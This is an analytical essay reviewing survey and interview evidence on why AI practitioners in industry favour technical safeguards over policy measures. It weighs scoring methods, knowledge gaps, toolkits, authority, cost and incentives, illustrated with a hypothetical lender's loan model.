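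Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The organisational score gives partial credit, so a company that is still rolling out a risk management framework gets 75 points out of 100 for it. The operational score gives 100 points for a measure only if the company requires it for all relevant systems, and zero otherwise, so a company that is still rolling out a bias test gets no points for it.

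The published results for six data-quality measures allow a fairer comparison. On average, 46% of the companies that answered had fully adopted each measure, 33% were rolling it out, 14% used it ad hoc and 6% were considering it. If those stages are worth 100, 75, 50 and 25 points, the average score is 79. On a stricter scale of 100, 50, 25 and 0, it is 66. The paper's regression results imply an average organisational score between the two, at about 70. When both kinds of measure get partial credit, the gap largely disappears, at least for these six data-quality measures.

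Comparing only full adoption leads to the same conclusion. About 48% of companies had fully adopted a structured way to identify risks, almost the same as the 46% average for the data measures. This item is the closest to an impact assessment. Reuel and colleagues describe it as starting from a system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it may affect.

The two scores don't separate policy from technical measures cleanly, either. Operational maturity includes third-party audits, training for users and ways for people to seek redress, while organisational maturity includes monitoring after release and cybersecurity. The reporting also contains errors. One chart gives the share of companies with an AI ethics board as 45.5%, and another as 25%.

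This sample favours policy much as the practitioners' sample favours technical work. The survey targeted companies that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years, and it excluded respondents who couldn't see how their company made decisions about responsible AI. Executives who set a policy are also likely to think well of it. Reuel and colleagues warn that respondents may have given socially desirable answers. The survey is therefore good evidence that large companies have policy measures on paper, but much weaker evidence that those measures affect any particular system.

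### Interviews with mixed and technical groups

A study that includes both managers and technical staff should produce results between those of the two surveys. For *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 42 people in ten European case studies between June and December 2018. The cases included a Dutch municipality, German health insurers and a large agribusiness. In each case, the researchers interviewed at least one person with technical expertise and one with managerial expertise.

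These interviewees readily described policy measures, including ethics review boards, codes of ethics and engagement with outside stakeholders. Stahl and colleagues note that this kind of organisational reflection had not featured strongly in the literature they reviewed. The interviewees also described technical work, nearly all of it to protect data, such as encryption and anonymisation. Some organisations hired penetration testers, who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Many interviewees considered their AI's technical robustness one of the main ways to ensure it was used ethically and safely.

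Interviewees hardly mentioned formal governance, even though at least some of their organisations had it. Stahl and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The interviewees may not have connected data governance or risk management with ethics, in which case even a study that includes managers will miss some policy measures. Alternatively, technical measures such as anonymisation may have been part of their organisations' data governance. If a company rule requires developers to remove names from bank records, the manager who wrote the rule could report a policy measure and the developer who removes the names a technical one, though both are describing the same safeguard.

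The study reports themes instead of counts, so it can't show which type of measure is more common. It is also old, and Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that organisations interested in ethics may have been more willing to take part.

When only developers were interviewed, they reported less activity of any kind. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe, all in technical roles, about privacy between June and August 2024. The developers knew of many ways to reduce privacy risks but reported little use of them beyond a few familiar methods, such as anonymisation and data cleaning. Similarly, the developers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey chose fairness constraints less often than data cleaning. This complicates the idea that technical people simply report technical measures, because the measures they reported most were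 a few basic ones.

The study also illustrates the problem with labels. Klymenko and colleagues showed each developer a list of 19 strategies in five categories. Four categories covered ways to process data or change a model. The fifth was called "organizational", but two of its three entries were alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and trusted execution environments (protected areas of computer hardware). The third was training data management. The list did not include impact assessments or staff training.

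Even so, six of the 25 developers brought up organisational measures themselves, such as training, guidelines and strong data governance, and three thought these were the most effective way to reduce risk. Some developers evidently have policy measures in mind that they could not report if given only a list of technical ones. The number could differ in another setting, since the researchers sent the questions in advance and acknowledge that this may have encouraged socially desirable answers.

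### Developers describing their organisations

The executives described their companies, while the developers in the privacy interviews mainly described their own knowledge and experience. Any difference between their answers could therefore come from their roles or from what they were asked. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) helps to separate the two because it surveyed a mostly technical group about their organisations. The survey ran from October to December 2024 and had 61 respondents, of whom 77% worked in development, 36% in management and 16% in governance. Some had more than one role.

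| What the organisation does | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Data preprocessing, such as balancing or reweighting | 67% |
| Ongoing monitoring of how inclusive its AI systems are | 51% |
| Bias audits of datasets | 41% |
| Algorithmic bias testing | 39% |
| External reviews of how inclusive its AI systems are | 23% |
| Regular audits of how inclusive its AI systems are | 21% |

Data preprocessing leads external reviews by 44 points here, too large a gap to be chance even with 61 people. The imbalance should have disappeared if it arose only because people described their own work. The wording also mentions balancing and reweighting, which partly answers the objection about ordinary data cleaning.

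The most common method respondents reported for ensuring diverse and inclusive datasets was anonymisation, at 62%. Anonymisation protects privacy but does not make a dataset more diverse, and it can make bias harder to find by removing group labels. Some respondents apparently reported whatever their organisation does with data, which supports the suspicion that figures for technical fairness work are too high.

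When asked how their organisation evaluates AI systems, 30% of respondents, or about 18 people, were unsure, and most of them were early in their careers. If all 18 worked for organisations that use external reviews, the figure for reviews would rise from 14 people to 32, or 52%. That would match the 51% for monitoring, but only if none of those organisations also monitored its systems. Respondents' uncertainty could explain the whole gap in principle, but this is unlikely.

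In total, 69% of respondents said that their organisation had governance structures or policies for diversity and inclusion in AI that were at least somewhat established, including 18% who said these were fully implemented. That is about the same share as for data preprocessing. Outside reviews and regular audits, which require someone to examine how the organisation's AI systems treat people, were less common.

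These respondents are no more representative than the others. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and social media for a survey about diversity. Seventy percent identified as Asian, and just over half had five years' experience or less. Because they differ so much from Baldwin and colleagues' mostly North American and European sample, a similar pattern in both groups is stronger evidence than either result alone.

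### How little of the evidence comes from observation

All of these studies depend on what people say. The best guide to whether anyone has checked what they say is an August 2026 review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. The reviewers searched computer science and other specialised databases, then followed citations forwards and backwards until they found nothing new. They kept 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, dating from 2019 to August 2025.

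| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks them about it. This method comes closest to observing everyday practice. Controlled experiments can test what changes people's behaviour, but usually in an artificial setting. Some studies used more than one method.

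Deng and colleagues also describe a field study by Passi and Jackson, who found that poor records of how a team had prepared its data and chosen its metrics made the evaluation of the results ambiguous. A survey could easily miss this, because a developer at the lender could truthfully report testing the loan model even if nobody else on the team could tell from the records what the test had measured.

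The review includes only studies with human participants, so it leaves out research based entirely on company disclosures or on the documentation published with models. Such documents would avoid the problem of faulty memories, but they could still flatter the company, which may publish an impressive impact assessment that nobody acted on. A company may also keep a thorough assessment confidential.

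The review is more informative about change over time. In studies from before 2023, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and few companies had coherent internal policies. More recent studies describe established testing procedures, mandatory checklists, oversight boards and work with outside specialists such as doctors. Both technical and policy measures seem to have spread, so a ranking from 2024 may already understate the use of either.

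Some of this growth may reflect the growth of the research itself. Deng and colleagues found two studies from 2019 and 49 from 2024, so there would be more reports of almost anything. Interviews with 27 people are also meant to explain how a practice works, not to measure how many companies follow it. Evidence from some parts of the world is sparse, and only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. The nine reviewers, five of them at Microsoft Research, had all written studies that qualified for inclusion, so they knew the field well but also had a stake in it.

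### How much of the imbalance is left

The evidence doesn't support the claim that companies neglect policy measures in general. Executives report structures and processes about as often as data measures when the two are scored comparably, and a mostly technical group reports governance policies about as often as data preprocessing. There is still a real but unsurprising difference in what individuals do, and a narrower difference between companies that varies by measure.

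The imbalance mostly disappears for impact assessments. Most of the developers who answered Baldwin and colleagues' question about their company said it conducts such assessments, and the executives' figures for identifying risks are close to those for data quality. But both questions allow loose answers, so thorough assessments could still be rare.

More of the imbalance remains for outside expertise. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 55% of managers said their company engages outside experts, but only 23% of Malik and colleagues' respondents reported external reviews. The two questions differ, since a company can take a lawyer's advice without letting an outsider examine its model. Companies may consult outsiders fairly often but rarely let them check a system. That would fit both figures, but no study here asked the same people both questions.

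Contingency plans are the hardest to judge. Reuel and colleagues asked companies about six reliability measures, including comprehensive test cases and failover plans, which keep a service running when a system breaks down. Between 26% and 35% of the companies that answered had fully adopted each measure, so failover plans can't be more than nine percentage points behind testing. But a failover plan would only keep the loan service available, not help applicants whom the model had wrongly refused. A lender could have an excellent one without having decided who would find those applicants and review their cases.

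## The view that knowledge and tools favour technical work

People who build AI systems learn to fix data and code, and they have plenty of software to help them. Few have learned to write an impact assessment, and the legal and ethical documents that might guide them are often too general to follow. If people choose safeguards based on what they know and the tools they have, a team could take ethics seriously and still do mostly technical work.

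### How engineers learn to see a harm

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the habit to the first day of a computer science course. Students learn to treat a system as a black box, defined entirely by its inputs and outputs. This abstraction makes a problem manageable by leaving out detail. They also learn to value portable code, which works unchanged in many settings. The same method for sorting cases into two classes can predict who will default on a loan, reoffend or do a job badly, and a developer can build it without knowing much about banks, courts or offices.

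A developer with technical training who hears that a loan model is unfair will look for the fault in the model's inputs or outputs. Selbst and colleagues consider this a mistake because fairness is a property of the whole lending process, and the model is only one part of that process. They describe several traps that follow from this mistake.

In the "framing trap", a team measures the fairness of the model alone, although people will act on its output. The paper's example is a court where the judge sees a defendant's risk score but doesn't always follow it, so a fairness guarantee for the score may not hold for the judge's decisions. The lender could make the same mistake. Its retrained model approved 162 of 300 applicants in group A and 88 of 200 in group B, a ratio of 0.81. Suppose a loan officer reviews the refusals near the cut-off and approves 20 more people in group A but only five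 more in group B. The approval rates become 60.7% and 46.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.77, below the four-fifths mark, but a test of the model alone would still give 0.81.

The "formalism trap" is treating a formula as the full meaning of a social idea. Selbst and colleagues point out that discrimination law is mainly about procedure, while fairness metrics are mainly about outcomes. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, for example, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. The four-fifths rule is only the first step in a legal argument. The employer can reply that the selection test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A developer can calculate the four-fifths ratio with one line of code but can't use a metric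 to determine whether an organisation had a good enough reason for what it did.

Selbst and colleagues also warn of "solutionism", in which nobody asks whether the system should exist. A team that starts from the model can improve it many times without asking that question. The lender's impact assessment, by contrast, ends with a decision by a director, who can cancel the project.

Selbst and colleagues make a conceptual argument for researchers who study fairness in machine learning, and they did not survey working engineers. Their argument helps explain why developers asked about bias think first of data. It is less consistent with how few developers report using fairness constraints, which are among the most abstract and portable fairness methods.

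### What the toolkits contain

Developers who want help with ethics often turn to a toolkit, a collection of software, guides or exercises. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for example, is a free software package for detecting and reducing bias. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill looked for toolkits in May and June 2021. They searched Google much as a practitioner would, with phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", and followed up references in research papers. They found 57 candidates and analysed 27 in depth.

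Most of the 27 tools treat ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Many of their designers also urge users to involve a wider range of people, but few explain how to do this or how to handle differences of power inside a company. A developer at the lender who wanted to compare error rates would therefore find much more help than one who wanted to consult debt advisers or persuade a reluctant manager.

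Wong and colleagues chose the 27 toolkits for variety, so the sample isn't representative of all toolkits. They looked for signs that people used each one, such as its search ranking or contributions to its code, but could not confirm how many did. They acknowledge that their earlier work led them to look for gaps between what companies say about ethics and what they do.

### Guidance that is hard to turn into a task

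Official definitions of fairness give developers little practical guidance. *Navigating Fairness* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) quotes Microsoft's definition, "AI systems should treat all people fairly." The paper also lists Google's recommendations, which are to set clear fairness goals, use representative data, check for unfair bias and analyse performance. These are much closer to tasks, and three of the four are technical. If most of the specific ethics guidance from companies concerns data and models, developers who follow it will mostly do technical work.

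Deng and colleagues found complaints about abstract guidance in more than 100 of the 161 studies they reviewed. One of those studies was Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners interviewed in other recent studies had the same trouble with their employers' policies.

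De Troya (2025) extends the argument about abstraction to communication between disciplines, where specialists necessarily simplify information when they pass it to another group. On this account, a lawyer who condenses a statute into a page for developers is also abstracting, and may leave out details the developers need.

### What practitioners know about ethics and law

Practitioners often cite a lack of knowledge. *AI Ethics* reports a survey from September 2021 to April 2022 in which 81.8% of respondents agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was a challenge. The next most common answers were the absence of a legal framework (69.7%) and a lack of bodies to monitor AI (68.7%). However, respondents rated a ready-made list of 15 challenges, and on average about 66% agreed with each, so only the figure for knowledge is well above average. The concern about the lack of a legal framework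 is also partly out of date, since the European Union adopted its AI Act, a broad law on AI systems, in 2024.

The same respondents saw "extra constraints", such as office politics and interference from management, as more damaging than ignorance. While 52% said ignorance had a moderate effect or less on transparency, 82% thought extra constraints had a major or catastrophic effect on fairness and accountability. Practitioners also ranked the lack of monitoring bodies second among the challenges, but the lawmakers (a group that included many lawyers) ranked it fifth. If training had taught practitioners to see ethics as purely technical, they would be unlikely to rank the lack of outside supervision higher than the lawmakers did.

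A few years earlier, even specialists may have given the law little thought. Fyrvald (2019) interviewed seven academics and practitioners for *Mitigating algorithmic bias in Artificial Intelligence systems*, a master's thesis at Uppsala University written in cooperation with IBM's Swedish company. The interviewees understood bias and its technical remedies, and discussed non-technical ones such as collaboration across disciplines, but showed little or no awareness of legal aspects. The practitioners largely built their own tools and relied on their own moral judgement. The sample is very small, and interviewees who didn't mention the law may still have known it.

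General awareness has grown since then. According to Deng and colleagues, studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness relevant to their work, while later studies describe practitioners who can explain why it matters. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Deng and colleagues found this awareness much more often than the skill to act on it.

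Baldwin and colleagues asked how familiar people were with the nine ethics principles and with eight governance initiatives, meaning laws, standards and official frameworks such as the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Familiarity is closer to awareness than to skill. Among people with experience of building AI, between 75.7% (for democracy and the rule of law) and 92.3% (for data protection) were at least somewhat familiar with each principle, compared with about 58% to 62% for the governance initiatives. Average ratings on a five-point scale, available for about 140 people, were 3.88 for principles and 2.86 for initiatives.

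Some of the gap may come from how the questions were worded. Almost anyone can feel familiar with "fairness and justice", whereas the NIST framework is a specific document that many people may never have looked at. Still, the figures are consistent with the idea that people know ethical principles better than the documents that set out procedures. Managers were the most familiar with the initiatives, and testers and security staff the least. People with no experience of building AI were much less familiar with them than people who had built it, by 36 percentage points for the NIST framework, so those who build AI are relatively well informed for the software industry.

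### The link between contingency plans and governance knowledge

If knowledge matters, people who know the governance initiatives better should use more policy measures. Baldwin and colleagues found this link for one measure, contingency plans, using a method called LASSO, which penalises the weight of each predictor so that the weights of weak predictors drop to zero. They started with data on 141 people and 142 possible predictors of a person's familiarity with governance initiatives, ranging from age to software tools. LASSO kept ten predictors, and an ordinary regression on those ten produced the final coefficients. Five were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

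| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Google Cloud AI | 0.251 | 0.090 |
| Uses LangChain, a library for building on language models | 0.240 | 0.091 |
| Uses autoencoders, a type of neural network | 0.192 | 0.084 |
| Creates contingency plans | 0.181 | 0.090 |
| Has only a high school degree | −0.213 | 0.085 |

Each coefficient is the difference in familiarity, in points on the five-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the predictor, with the other nine held constant. For a yes-or-no answer, a standard deviation is at most about 0.5. People who create contingency plans therefore rated their familiarity at least 0.36 points higher (0.181 ÷ 0.5) than otherwise similar people who don't. If only a fifth of respondents create such plans, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the difference is about 0.45 points.

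This doesn't show that learning about governance leads people to plan. The model uses planning to predict knowledge, and planning could lead people to learn about governance, since someone who has to write a plan may read the NIST framework to find out how. The employer could also cause both. For example, a bank might require contingency plans and send its staff on courses about regulation.

The rest of the table also gives reason for caution. Using Google Cloud AI has a larger coefficient than contingency planning, but a cloud service is unlikely to teach its users the EU AI Act. More likely, people with broad experience use more tools, make more plans and know more rules. Some respondents may also tick many boxes and rate themselves generously, which would make almost any two answers correlate.

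The estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about twice the estimate, and is probably too narrow because the predictors were picked for their fit to the same data used in the regression. This usually makes predictors look more reliable than they are. Even if none of the 142 predictors were related to familiarity, about seven would be expected to pass separate tests at the 5% level by chance, though LASSO is stricter than that.

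Impact assessments and work with experts were not among the ten predictors that LASSO kept. This is weak evidence against a link, because LASSO often keeps only one of several overlapping predictors. The security staff are harder for this view to explain, because half of those who answered reported an incident response plan for AI breaches, yet they were among the people least familiar with governance initiatives. They evidently learned to plan for emergencies from somewhere other than AI policy, though there were only about a dozen of them.

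Baldwin and colleagues also modelled how often 267 respondents considered ethics in their work, allowing each professional role its own starting level. Among people with the same experience and the same familiarity with principles, those one point more familiar with governance initiatives scored an average of 0.24 points higher on how often they considered ethics. Even the largest possible difference in familiarity, four points, corresponds to about one step on the scale, such as from "often" to "always". Years of experience made no clear difference.

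Baldwin and colleagues conclude from results like these that "specific knowledge of AI governance initiatives drives ethical practice". The word "drives" implies causation, which answers given at a single point in time can't establish. Baldwin and colleagues also call familiarity with governance the dominant predictor of considering ethics, citing a coefficient of 0.281, but in their results that is the coefficient for familiarity with principles.

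A regional comparison gives another reason for doubt. Knowing the EU AI Act had the largest coefficient of all the predictors of familiarity with the principles. Europeans knew the Act best, but on average they were the least familiar with every principle except data protection. If learning about the Act taught people the principles, Europeans should have been more familiar with them, unless something else held them back. In any case, someone who "always" considers ethics may still do only technical work, so this model can't explain why people choose one kind of measure over another.

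### Using tools without understanding them

Practitioners lack technical knowledge as well. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report shortages of expertise or training, even among people whose job is responsible AI. (The reviewers also count more than 120 studies in which companies give this work low priority, so the number of papers can't show which problem matters more.)

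In several interview studies, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the difference between two fairness metrics, disparate impact and equal opportunity. The lender's selection-rate ratio measures disparate impact. Equal opportunity compares only the people who deserve a favourable result, such as borrowers who would repay, so a model can pass on disparate impact and fail badly on equal opportunity.

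Many practitioners use the tools anyway. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found people applying every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then citing the metrics they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Participants in a 2022 study by the review's first author tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which often fails for the same reason that deleting the group column failed at the lender. Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists trust charts they didn't fully understand and use them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model.

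Ignorance alone can't explain why people avoid policy measures, because it would keep them away from fairness metrics too. A better version of the argument is that software lets people act without understanding. A fairness package returns a number to anyone who supplies predictions and group labels, and the number looks like a result. Impact assessments have no equivalent tool. A language model can now draft the document in a minute, but somebody still has to find out who a lender's applicants are and how a refusal affects them.

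Fairness toolkits don't explain why cleaning data for bias was among the top strategies in Baldwin and colleagues' survey. Practitioners told researchers that the toolkits mainly evaluate a model's predictions and offer little support for earlier stages, such as exploring the data. Fyrvald's interviewees were also already working on technical remedies in 2019, but studies before 2022 consistently found that few practitioners knew the toolkits, and regular use appears mainly in research from 2023 onwards. Toolkits may have strengthened a preference for technical work, but they probably didn't create it. Ordinary data skills, which developers need whether or not they care about ethics, are a more plausible source.

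Metrics may also give technical work less of an advantage as more teams build on generative models. A loan model gives one of two answers, which a tester can count. A chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of text, and it is often unclear which groups a given answer affects. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define "fair output" for such systems, let alone measure it. If convenient metrics are the main reason teams favour technical work, the imbalance should be smaller among teams that build on generative models. Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of system, so they can't be used to test this.

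### Lawyers and engineers

Other people in the company often have the knowledge that developers lack but find it difficult to pass on. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and engineers often have no training in explaining a fairness audit to managers, designers or compliance staff, while people with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions that a technical team can follow. In interview studies published between 2021 and 2024, many product managers and compliance professionals said they felt unprepared for this kind of communication. Some product managers and user researchers who tried to plan fairness testing underestimated the resources it required and its technical limits.

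At the lender, the lawyer might write that the model "must not discriminate indirectly through postcode". To act on this, the developer needs to know which groups to compare, on what measure, and how large a loss of accuracy would justify keeping postcode. The developer might reply that the selection-rate ratio is 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.98. The lawyer then needs to know whether that counts as evidence of discrimination, which a developer can't answer. The team still can't decide whether to keep postcode, even though both have done their jobs competently.

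In *AI Ethics*, 77% of respondents said that differing interpretations of principles have a major or catastrophic effect on transparency. Khan and his co-authors suggest that practitioners may think of transparency in technical terms, while lawyers and policymakers think of its wider social purpose.

Developers seem to care about the problem. Just over half of those in Baldwin and colleagues' survey (55.5%) wanted to work with AI ethicists and legal experts, while continuing education was the least popular form of help, at 39.4%. Some who chose to work with experts might avoid an actual meeting with a lawyer, but people who saw ethics as only a matter of data and code would have little reason to ask for one. The answers support the claim that developers lack knowledge, but they also suggest that many would rather have access to someone who knows the law than take courses to learn it themselves.

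### An impact assessment form designed with its users

If abstract guidance is the obstacle, a clearer form should help, and many forms already exist. By 2021, researchers had counted 38 methods of AI impact assessment, which varied widely in topic and format. Developers rarely publish how they designed a template, and evaluations are even rarer.

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs collected relevant passages from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations. Two compliance experts helped them sort the passages into topics, which became the first version of the template. The researchers then held half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, a few people at a time, and revised the template after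 each batch. They stopped at the fifth version, when the sessions no longer revealed significant new problems.

To test the template, the team filled it in for an app that supports people in meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared the finished report with a baseline that followed the usual structure of existing reports. They found the new report more complete and thought it covered a broader range of impacts. They could imagine using the template early to guide the design, as well as for compliance before release.

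The new format showed no clear advantage for communication between roles. Participants rated both reports as highly adaptable to different roles. The baseline may already have been good enough, or 13 participants may have been too few to reveal a difference.

The study's participants were also unusually well prepared. Bogucka and colleagues first sought people who already knew the EU AI Act, then asked them to recommend others. Nine of the people who helped design the template were researchers and only two were engineers. All of them received summaries of the three legal and technical frameworks before their session. A developer who has never read the Act might find the same form much harder to use. The participants judged a completed report, so the results don't show whether a busy team would fill one in, or change a system because of what it wrote.

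Other research suggests that format may matter. In user studies by Johnson and Heidari, students played different roles in an organisation, and the design of the template affected how they saw an AI system's risks and who they thought was responsible for them. Deng and colleagues describe Farsight, a tool that researchers designed with ten industry practitioners to help people identify possible harms while building a prototype. Listing harms is a central part of an impact assessment, so software can support policy work as well as technical work. The review also found that practitioners seldom used fairness checklists in early studies, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were adapting the items to their own routines.

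A better form will not help if the person filling it in doesn't take it seriously. Baldwin and colleagues asked AI researchers how they write the ethics statements in their papers, and half of those who described their difficulties complained of a lack of clear guidelines. But one, who seems to have understood the task, answered "Honestly I lie" and admitted to repeating the same two sentences about there being no risk.

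## The view that cost, authority and rewards decide

The researcher who reused the same two sentences evidently knew what an ethics statement was for, but writing a better one would have taken longer and brought no reward. Many people who build AI may be in a similar position. On this view, they know roughly which safeguards exist and use the ones they can complete alone, without delaying a release or asking permission.

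Suppose the lender plans to release its loan model in four weeks. The developer can reweight the records this afternoon. Consulting a debt adviser would take the full four weeks, with one week to agree a fee and a confidentiality agreement, two for the adviser to study the application process, and one for the team to reply, so any delay would postpone the release. The product manager would also have to ask a director for the money. If the adviser's suggestions work, some families in group B will avoid a wrongful refusal, but nobody at the lender will know which ones or get a bigger bonus. The developer, the product manager and the director could all think the consultation worthwhile and still not arrange it.

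The consultation costs money, needs a director's approval and brings no reward. These obstacles often occur together, but not always. For example, preparing a dataset can take weeks, but a developer seldom needs special approval for it because it is already part of the job.

### Who can delay a release

Some technology companies employ staff specifically to reduce the ethical risks of AI. Like ordinary developers, most of the 26 interviewed in 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lacked authority. An applied scientist who joined the preparations for a major launch three months before release summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

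Organisation theorists call this gap between stated policy and daily practice decoupling. They argue that a company adopts a policy to satisfy customers, the press or regulators, but doesn't change its daily work because doing so would make it less efficient. In a large company where departments work separately and nobody tracks results, staff may believe that the policy works, so decoupling needn't involve deliberate deceit.

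Product teams can have the final say in disputes over particular features. One ethics team wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests and outputs. The product team kept the capability, which it considered a selling point, but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system. Several of the ethics staff did not object to this arrangement. They thought their job was to supply information and that product managers should decide, since they also had to weigh a product's benefits and running costs.

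Product managers don't necessarily feel that they have this authority either. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 product managers in the United States, most at technology companies. Engineers and ethics staff often regard product managers as gatekeepers who decide what ships, but the interviewees described their role as upholding standards set by senior management. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked for ethical problems. One, whom the paper calls Peter, said "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If engineers leave ethical decisions to product managers, and product managers leave them to directors, a problem that several people have noticed may never reach anyone who feels responsible for it.

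Authority can also lead teams to use policy measures. At the companies with the most established procedures in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, product teams expected an ethics review before release, alongside their privacy, security and accessibility reviews, and prepared documents for it, including risk or impact assessments. The review was usually optional at first, with ethics staff chasing product teams to take part, and became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. Product teams can therefore handle the work of an impact assessment, and they do it when someone who can stop the release insists on it.

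### Staff, time and experts' fees

Practitioners in many studies describe the teams responsible for AI ethics as severely understaffed. According to Deng and colleagues, the literature repeatedly reports a shortage of specialists in policy, design and work with users. These specialists are the most likely to run a consultation or organise an impact assessment, so the shortage would reduce policy work more than technical work. Technical work also suffers, because companies assign engineers and data scientists to build the main model, leaving them little time for fairness testing.

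Ethics work usually has to fit the product team's timetable and budget. Practitioners interviewed in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that deadlines left them time for only superficial checks for bias. With one day to spare, a tester at the lender could still compare approval rates, skip the harder comparison of errors among borrowers who repaid, and truthfully report having tested for bias. A consultation is harder to shorten, because the adviser can't see anything until the confidentiality agreement is ready, and that may not happen before the release date.

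Good outside experts are expensive and have little free time. In two of the reviewed studies, by Hine and Barnaghi (2024) and by Hopkins and colleagues (2025), teams were keen to involve specialists in evaluating a model and tried to do so, but failed because the budget was too small and the timetables did not match. In healthcare, privacy rules also make it difficult for developers to show internal data to clinicians, and doctors and pharmacists rarely have time for several sessions. Obstacles like these could also explain why many developers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey wanted help from ethicists and lawyers but apparently seldom got it.

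Small companies have the least capacity for ethics work. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses and startups recognised that checking their models for bias was important, but had little time for it because they were under pressure to keep the business alive. In companies of various sizes, leaders often resisted when staff argued for ethics work that would cost money or delay a launch.

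Most of this evidence comes from people explaining why they or their colleagues did not do more. A shortage of time is easier to admit than a lack of interest, and staff who work on AI ethics have a reason to say that their teams need more money. The failed attempts to hire experts are stronger evidence, because those teams had already tried to act.

### What earns a promotion

Product managers' careers depend heavily on releases. An interviewee whom Smith and colleagues call Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that blocking a release without telling people how to proceed was a disaster for the company. Another, called Jack, said that employees watch their performance targets, which are all about growth and speed. He thought they would not prioritize responsible use of AI unless management measured them on it.

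Avoided harm is hard to turn into a target. The product teams described in *Minimum Viable Ethics* typically have two weeks to three months to meet a goal, and a harm that never happens gives them no figure to report at the end. One interviewee contrasted ethics work with a proposal that could contribute 20% to a team's main target by the end of the quarter.

Technical measures have an advantage here because many of them also improve the product. If the lender's tester finds that the model refuses creditworthy people in group B, fixing the error brings in more good loans. Presenting fairness and accuracy as matters of product quality helped ethics staff persuade product teams. This approach fails when fairness conflicts with product quality. A product manager who works on fairness said that if a fix would seriously harm the product and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually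 no way to get that work on the road today".

Documentation provides a rough test of whether rewards matter, because few people enjoy writing it. In studies from before 2023, practitioners who documented their models for ethical purposes usually did so on their own initiative, and companies rarely rewarded them. In some recent studies, high-quality documentation for model evaluation counts towards practitioners' performance targets, and Deng and colleagues report that this motivates people to keep up the work although it is laborious. Awareness of AI ethics and pressure from regulators grew over the same years, so the targets are probably not the only reason people keep it up. Still, documentation is a policy measure, and people do it when their employer rewards it.

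### What people in product teams report

Smith and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 303 people recruited through Prolific. Just under half were product managers and about a quarter worked in product marketing. The rest included designers and engineers. A fifth worked in information technology, 16% in manufacturing and 12% in retail. More than half lived in the United States.

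Respondents ticked the actions they take when using generative AI. The third column below gives Smith and colleagues' own classification of these actions as low-resource or high-resource. Low-resource practices are those one person can carry out without much support, such as reading a model's terms of service before giving it customer data. High-resource practices need a team, tools or specialised training. The last column shows whether each action is a technical or a policy measure.

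| Practice | Share of respondents | Resources | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Low | Both |
| Taking ethics training | 42.6% | High | Policy |
| Asking about the data or model to learn its limits | 38.3% | Low | Policy |
| Transparency, such as documentation | 30.7% | Low | Policy |
| Explainability methods, which help a team probe a model's behaviour | 30.4% | High | Technical |
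| Fairness or bias testing | 30.0% | High | Technical |
| Audits of generative AI tools | 25.4% | High | Both |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% | High | Technical |

Of the respondents, 19.8% reported no actions. In the interviews, product managers said they favoured steps that fitted their existing incentives or took little time, such as quickly sanity-checking a model's output and keeping private data out of other companies' models. These steps did not slow development or need a senior manager's approval.

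Cost may not be the reason for all the low figures. Participants only had to use generative AI in their everyday work, so the sample could include a marketer who drafts advertisements with a chatbot. That person has little reason to red-team the chatbot, even if doing so would cost little. The list also omitted impact assessments and contingency plans. It included working with colleagues responsible for AI fairness, the item closest to consulting experts, but the published results don't report that item.

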